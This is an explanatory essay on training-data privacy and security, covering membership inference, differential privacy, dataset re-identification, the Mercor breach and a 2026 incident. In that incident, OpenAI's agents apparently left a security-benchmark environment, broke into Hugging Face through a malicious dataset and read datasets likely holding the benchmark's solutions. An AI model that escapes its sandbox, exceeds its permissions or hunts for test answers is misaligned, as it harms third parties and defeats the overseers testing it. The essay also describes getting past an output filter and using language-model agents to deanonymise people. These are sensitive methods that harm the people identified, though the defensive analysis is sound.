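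Using more computation doesn't seem to make it much easier to tell whether a given text was in the training data. The strongest attacks train many models, some with the text and some without, to learn what difference it makes. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did this with models of up to a billion parameters, and their attacks stayed below an AUC of 0.7 in practical settings.

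Membership tests on language models therefore measure only a little besides date and topic. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) suggest two reasons. Models are trained on most text only once, among a huge amount of other text, so it may leave little imprint. Web text also overlaps so much that the line between included and excluded items is blurred.

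These weak results are consistent with the book studies, because a membership test has to work on typical items, most of which the model has barely memorised, while extraction succeeds on the few it has memorised very well. Extracting a long passage is strong evidence that it was in the training set, but failing to extract it doesn't show that it was absent, because the model may have trained on it without memorising it.

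### Removing duplicates and filtering answers

Repetition drives memorisation, so removing duplicates before training is an obvious precaution, and Cooper and colleagues list it among the training choices that strongly affect how much a model memorises. But finding every duplicate is difficult. A search for identical files misses a letter that reappears inside other documents, which happens constantly in company e-mail because every reply may quote the messages before it. Removing duplicates also can't guarantee that the model won't memorise a passage that appears only once.

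Filters and refusals act later, when the model answers. In experiments by Ahmed and colleagues, they stopped some attempts but were not reliable. Google's filter cut off Gemini 2.5 Pro's output until the team changed its requests and settings. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request and later complied with the same one. A filter also has to recognise the text it should block. That is feasible for a famous novel, but for private letters the filter would need an index of the letters, which is one more copy to protect.

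Filters run outside the model, so they offer no protection once somebody has the weights. This strengthens RAND's case for guarding weights, because whoever steals them may also get part of the training data. It equally supports keeping sensitive text out of the training set, since a leak of the weights cannot expose text the model was never trained on.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy limits memorisation during training. The definition is the same as the one given earlier for labels, except that the two datasets now differ by a whole record. With a small ε, training would probably have produced much the same model without that record. As *Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, no later computation on the trained model can weaken the guarantee, so it also holds against attacks not yet invented.

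The usual method, DP-SGD, changes how training combines its corrections to the weights. For each example i in a batch of B, it computes the gradient gᵢ, shortens it to a maximum length C if necessary, and adds random noise to the total:

g = (1/B) × [Σ gᵢ · min(1, C ÷ ‖gᵢ‖) + noise]

The cap limits any one example's influence, and the noise hides what remains. The noise doesn't grow with batch size, so a larger batch dilutes it.

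Google used this method for VaultGemma, a model with a billion parameters. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 with a negligible δ, so access to the model can multiply an attacker's odds that a given sequence was in the training set by at most e², or about 7.4. An attacker who thought the probability was 1% could raise that estimate to at most about 7%.

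The team then ran the standard 50-token test on roughly a million training samples. They detected no memorisation, even when they counted near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount.

The guarantee covers only a single sequence, not a whole document or person. The training mixture could include a document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. By the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies raise ε from 2 to 14. The bound is then e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, which is almost no limit. The formal protection is weakest for repeated text, which is also the text most at risk. The clean test result suggests that actual leakage is far below this worst case.

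VaultGemma is also much less capable than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. It scored 11.2 on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, compared with 39.8 for Gemma 3. Some of that gap may come from Gemma 3's newer training recipe. Sinha and colleagues put VaultGemma about level with ordinary models from five years earlier. Private image models are less accurate too. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) reports a score of 39.2% for a private image classifier with ε = 8 on ImageNet, a standard test on which the best ordinary models reach about 90%.

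A cheaper option is to take an ordinary public model and apply differential privacy only when adapting it to private data. Sinha and colleagues warn that this leaves the entire original training set exposed and can create a false sense of security. It may still be sensible for the bank, which has promised to protect its customers' letters, not the public web. The bank would have to count all of a customer's letters as one record. If it counted each letter separately, a customer who wrote twenty times about the same stolen card would get much weaker protection than one who wrote once.

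## People identified from dates and context in released datasets

Companies and researchers also publish datasets on purpose, usually after deleting the names. Suppose the bank released its archive with a random number in place of each customer's name but kept the time of every message. A customer's colleague who remembers that she lost her card one morning in March and argued with the bank about a fee that autumn could probably find her number and then read all her other messages.

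### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a better way of predicting which films its customers would like. To help contestants, it published 100,480,507 ratings by 480,189 subscribers, about an eighth of its customers. It had removed names and all other customer details, leaving an ID number, a film, a rating from one to five and a date in each row.

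Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed that Netflix was wrong to tell its customers that even someone who knew all his own ratings and dates probably couldn't find himself reliably in its released data. Netflix's reason was that it had released only a sample and altered some of it. Narayanan and Shmatikov obtained the real rating histories of some acquaintances and found two of them in the release. At most one of 306 ratings differed in the first record, and at most five of 229 in the second.

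The ID numbers contained no personal information, but they kept each subscriber's ratings together, and that made a match possible. The attacker knows a few films that someone has rated, perhaps from a conversation at work, and roughly when. He gives every record in the release a score:

Score = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 ÷ log(number of subscribers who rated film i)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the record contains film i with about the right rating and date, and 0 otherwise. In the Netflix tests, the researchers instead used a sliding scale, on which a film counts for less the further apart the ratings and dates are. Rare films count for more because fewer other people could have rated them.

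Suppose a colleague mentions a blockbuster that 150,000 subscribers rated, a comedy that 3,000 rated and a documentary that 50 rated. If each film's weight is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of its number of ratings, the weights are about 0.08, 0.12 and 0.26. A record that matches the blockbuster and the comedy scores about 0.21, while one that matches the blockbuster and the documentary scores about 0.34. Both records match two of the three films, but the second is the better candidate because it matches the film that the fewest subscribers rated.

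The attacker accepts the best record only if its lead over the runner-up is more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the lead of 0.13 is 2.6 standard deviations, so he accepts. This rule helps him avoid naming a stranger when his target isn't in the sample. When the researchers deleted a target's record and ran the search again, it usually found no match.

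| What the attacker knows | Records identified |
|---|---|
| 8 ratings, 2 of them possibly wrong, with dates up to 14 days out | 99% |
| 2 ratings, with dates up to 3 days out | 68% |
| 8 ratings of films outside the 500 most popular, 2 possibly wrong, no dates | 84% |

Comparing the first and last rows doesn't isolate the effect of the dates, because the films in the last row are also rarer, which helps the attacker. The effect is clearer when the attacker knows only two films, which are usually enough to find the record with dates but not without them. Restricting the last test to less popular films makes it only slightly less realistic, since 80% of subscribers had rated at least ten such films.

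Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the release with the public ratings of a few dozen users of IMDb, a film website, to connect records to people. Two users matched, with leads of 28 and 15 standard deviations, while nearly all the others had leads of 2 or less. One match rested mainly on ratings and the other mainly on dates. One user's Netflix record included strong opinions on political and religious films that his public ratings didn't reveal. Nobody confirmed the matches with the users, and the sample was too small to show how many IMDb users an attacker could find.

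Netflix nevertheless planned a second contest. The new data would have included customers' ages, genders and ZIP codes, according to Princeton CITP's *Netflix's Impending (But Still Avoidable) Multi-Million Dollar Privacy Blunder*. In November 2009 staff of the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, wrote to Netflix about the risk of re-identification and what the company had promised its customers. A lawsuit followed under a federal law that forbids video rental firms to publish customers' film preferences, according to Associated Press' *Privacy issues nix Netflix movie-picking contest* (2010). IAPP's *Netflix Cancels Plans for Second Contest* (2010) describes the plaintiff as a lesbian mother who had not come out.

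Netflix cancelled the contest in March 2010 and settled the suit. According to the law blog Privacy and Data Protection (2010), it also agreed to give any future dataset only to researchers who signed a contract limiting its use. In an open letter to Netflix, the two researchers called it a sad day and wrote that they had expected a second release with better protection, for example by including only customers who opted in (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2010).

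### Harmless facts in combination

Deleting names fails to make a dataset anonymous because a few ordinary facts can together identify a person. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets*, trace this idea back at least sixty years. The best-known example is an estimate that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together identify 87% of Americans.

Simple arithmetic shows why the figure is so high. Suppose a ZIP code has 8,000 residents, half of them women. Eighty years contain about 29,000 possible birth dates, so each of the 4,000 women has only about a 13% chance of sharing her birth date with another woman in the ZIP code.

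A publisher can't prevent re-identification by listing the dangerous fields in advance, because which facts identify someone depends on what is unusual about her and what the attacker knows. In viewing records, an obscure documentary and a date can be enough to identify a subscriber, while a blockbuster does little to distinguish most subscribers from one another.

### Interviews matched to their speakers

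The Netflix method needs both datasets to be tables, so free text used to have some extra protection. Someone had to read it, decide what to look up and check the results, which could take a skilled investigator hours. Language models with web search can now do this work cheaply.

In December 2025 Anthropic published partly redacted transcripts of 1,250 interviews in which an AI asked professionals how they use AI at work. The 125 scientists interviewed described a recent project from first idea to final result, which is sometimes enough to find the resulting paper.

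Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a model to pick out the 24 scientists who seemed to mention published work in their transcripts. A second model searched the web for matching publications and rated its confidence in each match. It gave its top rating to matches for seven transcripts, and Li confirmed six of them by hand. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a paper with several authors only shows that the scientist is probably one of them. In the seventh case, which Li rejected, the project was probably still unpublished, but the model had found earlier papers by much the same team.

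Li told Anthropic about this a day after the release and suggested taking the dataset down and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to publication of the raw transcripts, and that it had advised them not to share identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the consent terms in the dataset's description but had done nothing more by 8 January 2026.

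That reply addresses permission better than it addresses what people expected. The script for the general workforce interviews included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Some scientists criticised their colleagues or described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow.

Two later attempts used the same transcripts. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to identify 33 scientists. They judged that their agent had identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the other 22. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tried all 1,250 interviews. Their first pass produced 124 confident answers, but 60 of those came from searches that had only found Anthropic's dataset on the web. They then repeated the search and, for nearly every match, required the same name in at least three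 runs out of four. That left 43 people, or 3.4%, with scientists over-represented. They notified Anthropic and published no names.

Most participants therefore remain unidentified, and nobody outside Anthropic can be sure about the 43. To test identification against known answers, Wen and Li generated 822 fictional interviews from facts about real people who had given their names on Reddit. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of cases. Three models whose weights anyone can download did so in 15% to 28% of cases without web search, relying on what they had learned in training.

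The attacker can also sort good guesses from bad ones by asking the model how confident it is. For the six strongest set-ups with search, keeping only confident answers raised the share of correct answers from 18–45% to 89–97%. These people were easier to find than most, since many were journalists, filmmakers or company founders with public web pages. Even within this group, confident answers correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors, averaged over all set-ups.

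### Pseudonymous accounts at scale

Lermen and colleagues also tested accounts on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. They took 338 users who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the links and other direct identifiers, and gave an agent a summary of each user's posts. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. People who link to their profiles aren't trying to stay anonymous, so the success rate is probably lower for users who are.

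In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues searched for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. A model summarised each account, and embeddings of the summaries produced a shortlist of the 100 most similar. A model then chose one candidate, and another checked the choice and rated its confidence. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of the named matches were correct, the method found 45.1% of the people. The embedding search alone found 4.4%, and an adapted version of the Netflix method found 0.1%.

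A similar test used only what Reddit users had written about films in different forums. When 90% of the matches it proposed were correct, the method found 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

These tests assumed that everyone had an account to find. In practice many people don't, and every name the attacker gives for one of them is false. Let π be the share of people who have a matching account, T the share of those whom he matches correctly, F the share of those whom he matches wrongly, and E the share of people without an account for whom he names one anyway. The share of his matches that are correct is then

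πT ÷ (πT + πF + (1 − π)E)

Suppose T is 45% and both F and E are 0.5%. If everyone has an account, 99% of his matches are correct. If only one person in a hundred has one, more than half are wrong. He can compensate by accepting only matches he is more confident in, but he will then find fewer people. On Reddit histories that the researchers had split in two, the method still found at least 9% of the people who could be found, with 90% of its matches correct, even if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

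False matches are also harmful, because they attach one person's opinions to someone else's name. In Wen and Li's tests, when a model had the right person in its search results but failed to name them, it named someone else about four fifths of the time.

### What each remedy takes from the data

Making the dates coarser in a table like Netflix's does little to stop an attacker who knows enough of a person's films, because it has the same effect as the attacker remembering the dates imprecisely. The 99% in the first row of the Netflix results already allows for dates that are two weeks out. Schneier (2007), in *Why "Anonymous" Data Sometimes Isn't*, concludes that removing some ratings or changing the timestamps makes the attack only slightly harder.

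Removing the dates stops someone who knows two of the films a subscriber rated from identifying that subscriber, but often doesn't stop someone who knows eight. It also prevents contestants from studying how tastes change. Netflix could have removed the ID numbers too, so that nobody could tell which ratings came from the same person. That would have stopped the matching completely, but it would also have made the data useless, since a recommendation system learns from which films the same people like.

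This problem is harder with interviews, because the identifying details are often the ones a researcher wants. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) measured how well editing transcripts protects speakers and how much of the transcripts' value it preserves. They took 53 of Anthropic's transcripts that an agent had already traced to the speaker or to a small group, such as a paper's authors. They edited these in various ways, then used three models to try to identify the speakers again. They measured value by how many links a reader could still recover between a fact about the speaker and a point she made.

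| Remedy | Still identified, out of 53 | Value kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names, places and similar items | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a language model, with a short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Repeated rewriting to hide eight standard attributes, such as age and job | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| Rewriting fitted to each transcript | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |
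| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |

The fourth method works best because it doesn't rely on a fixed list. A model with web search first finds the details that could identify the speaker, and other models then replace only the passages that contain them. This method has no formal privacy guarantee, and a stronger attacker may find what these three missed. Differential privacy offers one, but here it requires randomly changing individual words, which ruins a long interview before fully protecting it.

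Masking performed just as badly in Wen and Li's tests on 143 of their fictional interviews. It changed 0.42% of the characters, and at least one of twelve attackers still identified the speaker in 85.3% of cases. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the attackers' average success from 75.1% to 34.2%. Some models' responses described the resulting contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. Replacement also puts falsehoods into the data, which is a serious drawback for a researcher studying how people in a certain job use AI.

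Synthetic data are safe only if they don't reproduce one real person's details. Wen and Li's interviews contain nothing that anybody said, but models still identified nearly half of the people they were based on. The researchers deliberately made this an unfavourable case by basing each interview on one individual. Records that mix details from many people should be much safer, but they may lose the unusual combinations of details that make individual interviews worth reading.

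Controlled access keeps the data intact and restricts who can use them, as Netflix promised to do after 2010. Wen and Li have chosen it for their own collection and are building a service that lets researchers run tests without receiving the transcripts. People without access can't check published results or find new uses for the data, and a contract doesn't protect the data from theft.

### Traceability against privacy

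The source and time fields that help a developer remove poisoned items can also identify people. So can the records used to trace a dishonest annotator, because they must show which votes came from the same person. The developer can use a random number instead of the annotator's name, but the number still links the annotator's votes, as Netflix's ID numbers linked each subscriber's ratings.

Publishing the checksum of an unredacted text can also reveal what was removed, because anyone can check a guess at the missing words by filling them in and computing the checksum. If the missing words are a telephone number, a program can try every possibility. A checksum of the edited text avoids this, but it shows only that nobody has changed the text since the edit. If the publisher has replaced true details with false ones, a later user can't tell a protective change from a hostile one without the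 original.

A sensible compromise is for the publisher to release the edited items under new random numbers and keep the originals, their sources and the list matching them to the released items under restricted access. An auditor can then trace a suspicious item, but an ordinary user can't. The private record becomes an attractive target for attackers, and outsiders have to trust the publisher about where the data came from. But destroying the record would also harm privacy in one way, because the publisher could no longer tell which transcript to delete when a participant withdraws her consent.

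## The Mercor breach of 2026: datasets held by a supplier

Companies that produce training data for others also keep private records linking people to their work. Mercor, founded in San Francisco in 2023, hires doctors, lawyers, journalists and other specialists to produce data for AI developers. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Intruders breached Mercor in March 2026. There is no public evidence that they changed any data, so this section treats the breach as theft.

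### What Mercor makes

El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes a school social worker in Florida who works for Mercor in the evenings. Her team of 40 writes tasks based on invented cases. In one task, a model has to write the developmental history of a primary-school pupil who needs an individual education plan, from interview notes, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds information. She thinks hundreds of people work on the project.

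The invented case file is raw data and the reviewers' verdicts are labels. To produce consistent verdicts, reviewers need instructions on what a good history contains and which mistakes are serious. A grading rule assigns points according to these instructions, for example two for using the medical report and none for an answer that makes up a diagnosis. Selection rules then determine which finished tasks go into the dataset.

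Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* reports that Mercor keeps the specialists "fully in the dark" about which company's model they are training.

### From a security scanner to Mercor

The attack reached Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software package that connects applications to AI services. It had started with Trivy, a tool that checks software for security flaws. SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* dates the Trivy attack to about a week before the one on LiteLLM.

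In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, say they think the attackers got from Trivy to LiteLLM through LiteLLM's build system. The system didn't require a fixed, checked version of the Trivy scanner, so it ran a compromised one. It ran the scanner in the same environment as every other step, so the scanner could read the long-lived passwords kept there for publishing new releases.

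On 24 March the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library from which Python programmers download software. (SecurityWeek and some other outlets give 27 March.) PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), or about three hours according to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*. The malicious code searched each machine for passwords, cloud keys and database logins and sent them to an address that imitated LiteLLM's own. Users whose software specified an exact earlier version were safe. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary from August, reports that the attack affected more than 2,500 organisations.

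On 30 March somebody offered Mercor's data for sale on the messaging service Telegram, according to ClaimDepot, a website that tracks class actions. Within two days Mercor confirmed that the LiteLLM attack had affected it, and SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) lists it as the first victim to do so publicly. The LiteLLM attackers call themselves TeamPCP, but an older extortion gang, Lapsus$, claimed the theft from Mercor. Security researchers believe the two groups work together. It is unclear how Lapsus$ got the data.

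### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

At first Mercor confirmed only that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected, that it had contained the incident and that outside experts were investigating. It didn't answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims.

Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of data from Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) breaks this down into 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, and roughly three terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents. On these figures, nearly three quarters of the data concerned the workers, and no category consists of customers' training data. This is only weak evidence that customers' material was safe, because a labelling manual takes up little space and could be in the database or in a chat message. The samples that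 Lapsus$ published appeared to include internal chat, support tickets, and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

The most alarming claim came from The Next Web, which drew on a report in Wired to say that the breach may have exposed how several developers select data, label them and train their models. This was an inference from Mercor's position as a supplier to all of them, since nobody had published a stolen manual describing these methods. The Next Web also presents the four-terabyte figure as Mercor's own finding, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) notes that Mercor had not validated it.

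Mercor (2026) published its fullest account on 25 June, announcing that the investigation was complete. It said that only "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts had sensitive information affected, and that there was no evidence of fraudulent use. It said the effect on customer information was also very limited, because many customers have the work done on their own platforms. The account doesn't give the number of people or the amount of data affected, or describe the customer information.

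A very limited subset of five million people can still be large, since 1% would be 50,000. Most of the five million have probably never done paid work for Mercor. Kommersant's *ИИ-компанию Mercor обвинили в раскрытии персональных данных работников партнерам*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Mercor hired about 30,000 contractors in 2025. According to an estimate in one lawsuit, the breach exposed more than 40,000 people, which is compatible with Mercor's wording.

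### Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic

Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, as a spokesperson confirmed to the Wall Street Journal in April. OpenAI continued its projects while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. Anthropic had made no public comment by early April, although the same Next Web article reports that it was investigating.

Mercor wrote in June that "all frontier labs have increased their work with us" over the previous few months. Meta has since said that it ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. The two statements are consistent only if Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published findings about what it lost.

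### Why the instructions may be worth more than the examples

A rival developer that got hold of 500 finished tasks from the social-work project could train on them and would probably get a model that writes somewhat better developmental histories. The labelling instructions would be more useful, because the rival would learn from them that the other developer is training its model for school social work, which errors that developer considers serious, and when it accepts an answer as good enough. The rival could then hire its own social workers and produce as many examples as it could pay for.

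Selection rules can also reveal a model's weaknesses. If a rule keeps only tasks that the current model fails at least half the time, anyone with the rule and the accepted tasks has a list of what the model does badly.

The instructions also stay useful for longer than the examples. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argued the same about know-how in general. However, a thief still needs money and staff to use the instructions.

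Mercor can hide a customer's name from its contractors, but its own records presumably show who is paying for each project. A competitor would be much more interested in a grading rule for developmental histories if it knew whose rule it was, so one line of metadata naming the customer may be worth more than thousands of examples.

American law can protect labelling instructions as a trade secret if they are valuable because competitors don't know them and their owner takes reasonable steps to keep them secret. The second condition is harder to meet in this business because hundreds of contractors have to read the instructions to do their work.

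These fears may well be exaggerated. Nobody has shown that a competitor obtained any instructions from Mercor, or that it would have gained much from them. Large developers hire each other's staff and buy from the same suppliers, so they may already know much about each other's methods. Rules written around one model's weaknesses go out of date when its developer replaces the model. A company that knowingly used stolen instructions would also risk a lawsuit. Mercor's explanation is plausible, although the company benefits from playing down the damage. If the most sensitive projects ran on customers' own platforms, the intruders may never have reached them.

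The developers' own behaviour doesn't settle the matter. Meta's departure shows that it no longer wanted to take the risk, but not that it lost anything. OpenAI also cut ties with a data supplier, Scale AI, in 2025, days after Meta had invested billions in it. Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025) reports that OpenAI was already winding down the work, which met only a small part of its data needs, so the split isn't clear evidence that OpenAI feared a competitor would learn its methods.

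### The contractors' losses

The harm to workers is better established, since Mercor accepts that the breach affected some people's sensitive information. It began notifying them on 25 June, three months after the attack, and offered them identity protection. Contractors can't change their faces or voices the way a developer can change its labelling instructions for the next project. Applicants also had little choice about providing this material. The social worker in Florida, for example, had to talk on camera to an AI interviewer before she got any work.

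Contractors began suing Mercor on 1 April. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026) reports at least seven class actions by 23 April, citing the Wall Street Journal. The lawsuits allege that the breach exposed interview recordings, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. The complaint that is the source of the 40,000-person figure accuses Mercor of failing to maintain basic security, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*.

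Apart from the breach itself, plaintiffs claim that Mercor monitored contractors' computers and shared the results with clients, and that it used recorded job interviews to train AI models. If the claim about interviews is true, the recordings were training data as well as personnel records, and applicants may have contributed to a dataset while thinking they were only being assessed. Mercor calls the claims speculative and denies breaking any law.

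### Several developers with one supplier

When competitors share a supplier, one breach can expose all of them. Suppose four developers each use a different supplier, and each supplier independently has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance that all four developers are affected in the same year is less than one in 100,000, compared with 5% if they share one supplier.

On average, the same number of developers suffer a breach whether or not they share a supplier. Sharing lowers the chance that at least one of them does from about 19% to 5%. But a shared supplier is a more attractive target, because one break-in yields four companies' secrets, so its own risk may well be higher than 5%. On the other hand, it might be able to afford better security than four small firms.

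Separate suppliers are less independent than this calculation assumes, because they may all install the same free software. An attack on a package as popular as LiteLLM could reach all four at once.

A developer that produces its own data still risks exposing it. In April 2026 Meta began recording the keystrokes and screens of its American employees to train AI. Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach* reports that in June Meta discovered that its entire workforce could access these records. Meta suspended the programme after an initial fix failed, though it had no indication that anyone had looked at the data improperly.

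### Two earlier exposures without a break-in

Scale AI had already exposed labelling instructions without being hacked. In June 2025 Business Insider reported that it could open 85 of Scale's Google Docs, which contained thousands of pages about projects for customers such as Google, Meta and xAI, some of them marked confidential. Scale had let anyone with the link open the documents, apparently because that was the easiest way to reach a large and changing workforce. Outsiders could also edit some of them, so an attacker who changed a labelling manual could have led honest annotators to poison a whole project's labels. Scale disabled public sharing after the report.

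Microsoft's AI researchers published a link to some open training data, but a wrong setting made the link open the entire storage account. In September 2023 the security firm Wiz disclosed that it had found 38 terabytes there, including backups of two employees' computers, passwords and more than 30,000 internal messages. The link also let visitors change or delete files. Microsoft cancelled it two days after Wiz reported the problem, and stated that no customer data had been exposed.

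Encrypting the files would probably not have prevented any of these exposures, because storage systems decrypt files for anyone who presents a valid password or link. Scale needed to share each document only with named accounts and remove people when they left a project. This takes some effort with thousands of short-term workers, which is presumably why the company didn't do it. Microsoft could have limited its link to one folder, made it read-only and set it to expire after a few weeks. An automatic search for links that grant too much access would have caught the mistake without relying on the researcher who made it.

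Mercor's case is harder because the weakness was in somebody else's software. Waiting a day before installing new releases would have been enough, since PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours. Dholakia and Jaff plan a similar delay for the packages LiteLLM uses. Separate storage and passwords for each customer would have limited what an attacker could access with stolen credentials.

Mercor could have protected the workers most effectively by keeping less data. It could delete identity documents once it has checked them, and interview recordings once it has made a hiring decision. Its published list of improvements includes software audits, regular password changes and round-the-clock monitoring, but no commitment to delete anything.

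## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026: a dataset as the way in and as the target

In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts public datasets and models, by uploading a dataset. The agents had left the environment where OpenAI was testing them on a security benchmark. The only customer content they read at Hugging Face was datasets.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that a malicious dataset had run code on a processing server through a dataset loader and a configuration file. The company did not yet know whose agents were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model. The recovered records of the whole campaign cover 9 to 13 July. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, estimates that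 the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days, starting on 11 July.

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models, datasets or Spaces (web applications that users host there). It also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. Developers train models on datasets from the site, so a few altered datasets could have poisoned many models.

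Dubach points out that the agents had obtained write permissions and reached an internal database, service credentials and some source code, so the finding doesn't mean that they were unable to change anything. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, as saying that the agents issued every destructive cloud command in a mode that only simulates the result. Intruders who wanted to do damage could have left that mode off.

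### Why a dataset can act as a program

Software that opens a dataset needs instructions that specify which files belong together, which column holds the labels and how to unpack each item. These instructions are metadata, and some software runs them as commands.

The clearest example is a loading script, a small program that a publisher ships with the data so that users don't have to write their own code for an unusual format. But anyone who opens the dataset then runs a stranger's program. Hugging Face's software library used to run such scripts, later made users confirm that they trusted the author, and dropped support for them in July 2025, according to trackr.live's *The Hugging Face Breach Is a Dataset-Pipeline RCE Wearing an AI Costume*. The article cites a study that monitored more than 176,000 datasets on the site and found nine malicious loading scripts. That is about one in 20,000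 datasets, though presumably the share is higher among datasets that had a script.

A configuration file can also be used to attack a server, although it looks safer because it seems to contain only settings. Suppose the bank stores its letters in monthly files, and the configuration gives their names as "letters-" followed by a placeholder for the month. A program called a template engine fills in the placeholder. Many template engines can also evaluate expressions, for instance to put the month in capitals. If the engine doesn't limit what an expression can do, whoever writes the configuration can make the server run other code. On a public platform, anyone with an account may be able to write one.

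Some scientific file formats let one file refer to another for part of its contents, so researchers don't have to copy huge tables. This is harmless on a researcher's own computer, but a server that opens a stranger's file and follows the reference may read one of its own private files and return the contents as if they were part of the stranger's data. The stranger's file contains no program, so a scan for malicious code would find nothing.

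Hugging Face's first report described one of the two weaknesses as a loader that ran remote code. Its fuller account of 27 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), instead describes a file that pointed to other files, and removing loading scripts would not have fixed that weakness. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the passage.

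In the scheme of Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues, someone who uploads a dataset to a public site can only *contribute*, which is close to the weakest capability. This ranking assumes that the site treats uploads purely as data. If an upload can control the software that reads it, the uploader may gain power over everything that software can reach, including other people's datasets. Checksums and signatures don't help, because the malicious file is exactly what its author uploaded.

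#### Safer ways to process uploads

A platform can limit uploads to data formats that don't support instructions, such as plain tables with a fixed type for each column. It can also restrict configuration files by having publishers choose from a list of settings instead of writing expressions. Publishers of unusual material, such as medical scans, then have to convert it and may lose detail. Some risk remains because even a program that reads plain tables can have bugs.

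The platform should therefore also process each upload on an isolated, temporary machine that can't reach the internet or anyone else's files. Doing this for many uploads takes time and money, and isolation software has flaws of its own.

Keeping credentials off the machine limits the damage if the other two measures fail. The machine can pass its output to a second service, which checks that the output is an ordinary table and stores it using its own credentials. According to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, the agents relied mainly on exposed service credentials once they could run code at Hugging Face. It recommends short-lived credentials with as few permissions as possible. LiteLLM had made a similar mistake by running a security scanner in the same environment as its publishing credentials.

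Removing credentials is probably the most worthwhile of the three remedies, because it works even against a flaw nobody foresaw. Hugging Face has closed the two routes, replaced the affected credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its servers. It did not say in its disclosure whether the machines that process uploads still hold credentials.

### The five datasets

The benchmark was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in software. The agent proves it succeeded by submitting a "flag", a secret string that it is supposed to reach only through that weakness. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do.

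Hugging Face concluded that the agents had guessed it might host the benchmark's solutions. In the first version of its July timeline, the company wrote that the customer content the agents had read consisted of challenge solutions stored in five datasets. The corrected version refers to five datasets "whose names and files suggest a connection" to the challenges and solutions of ExploitGym and a related benchmark, CyberGym. Dubach dates this change to 30 July.

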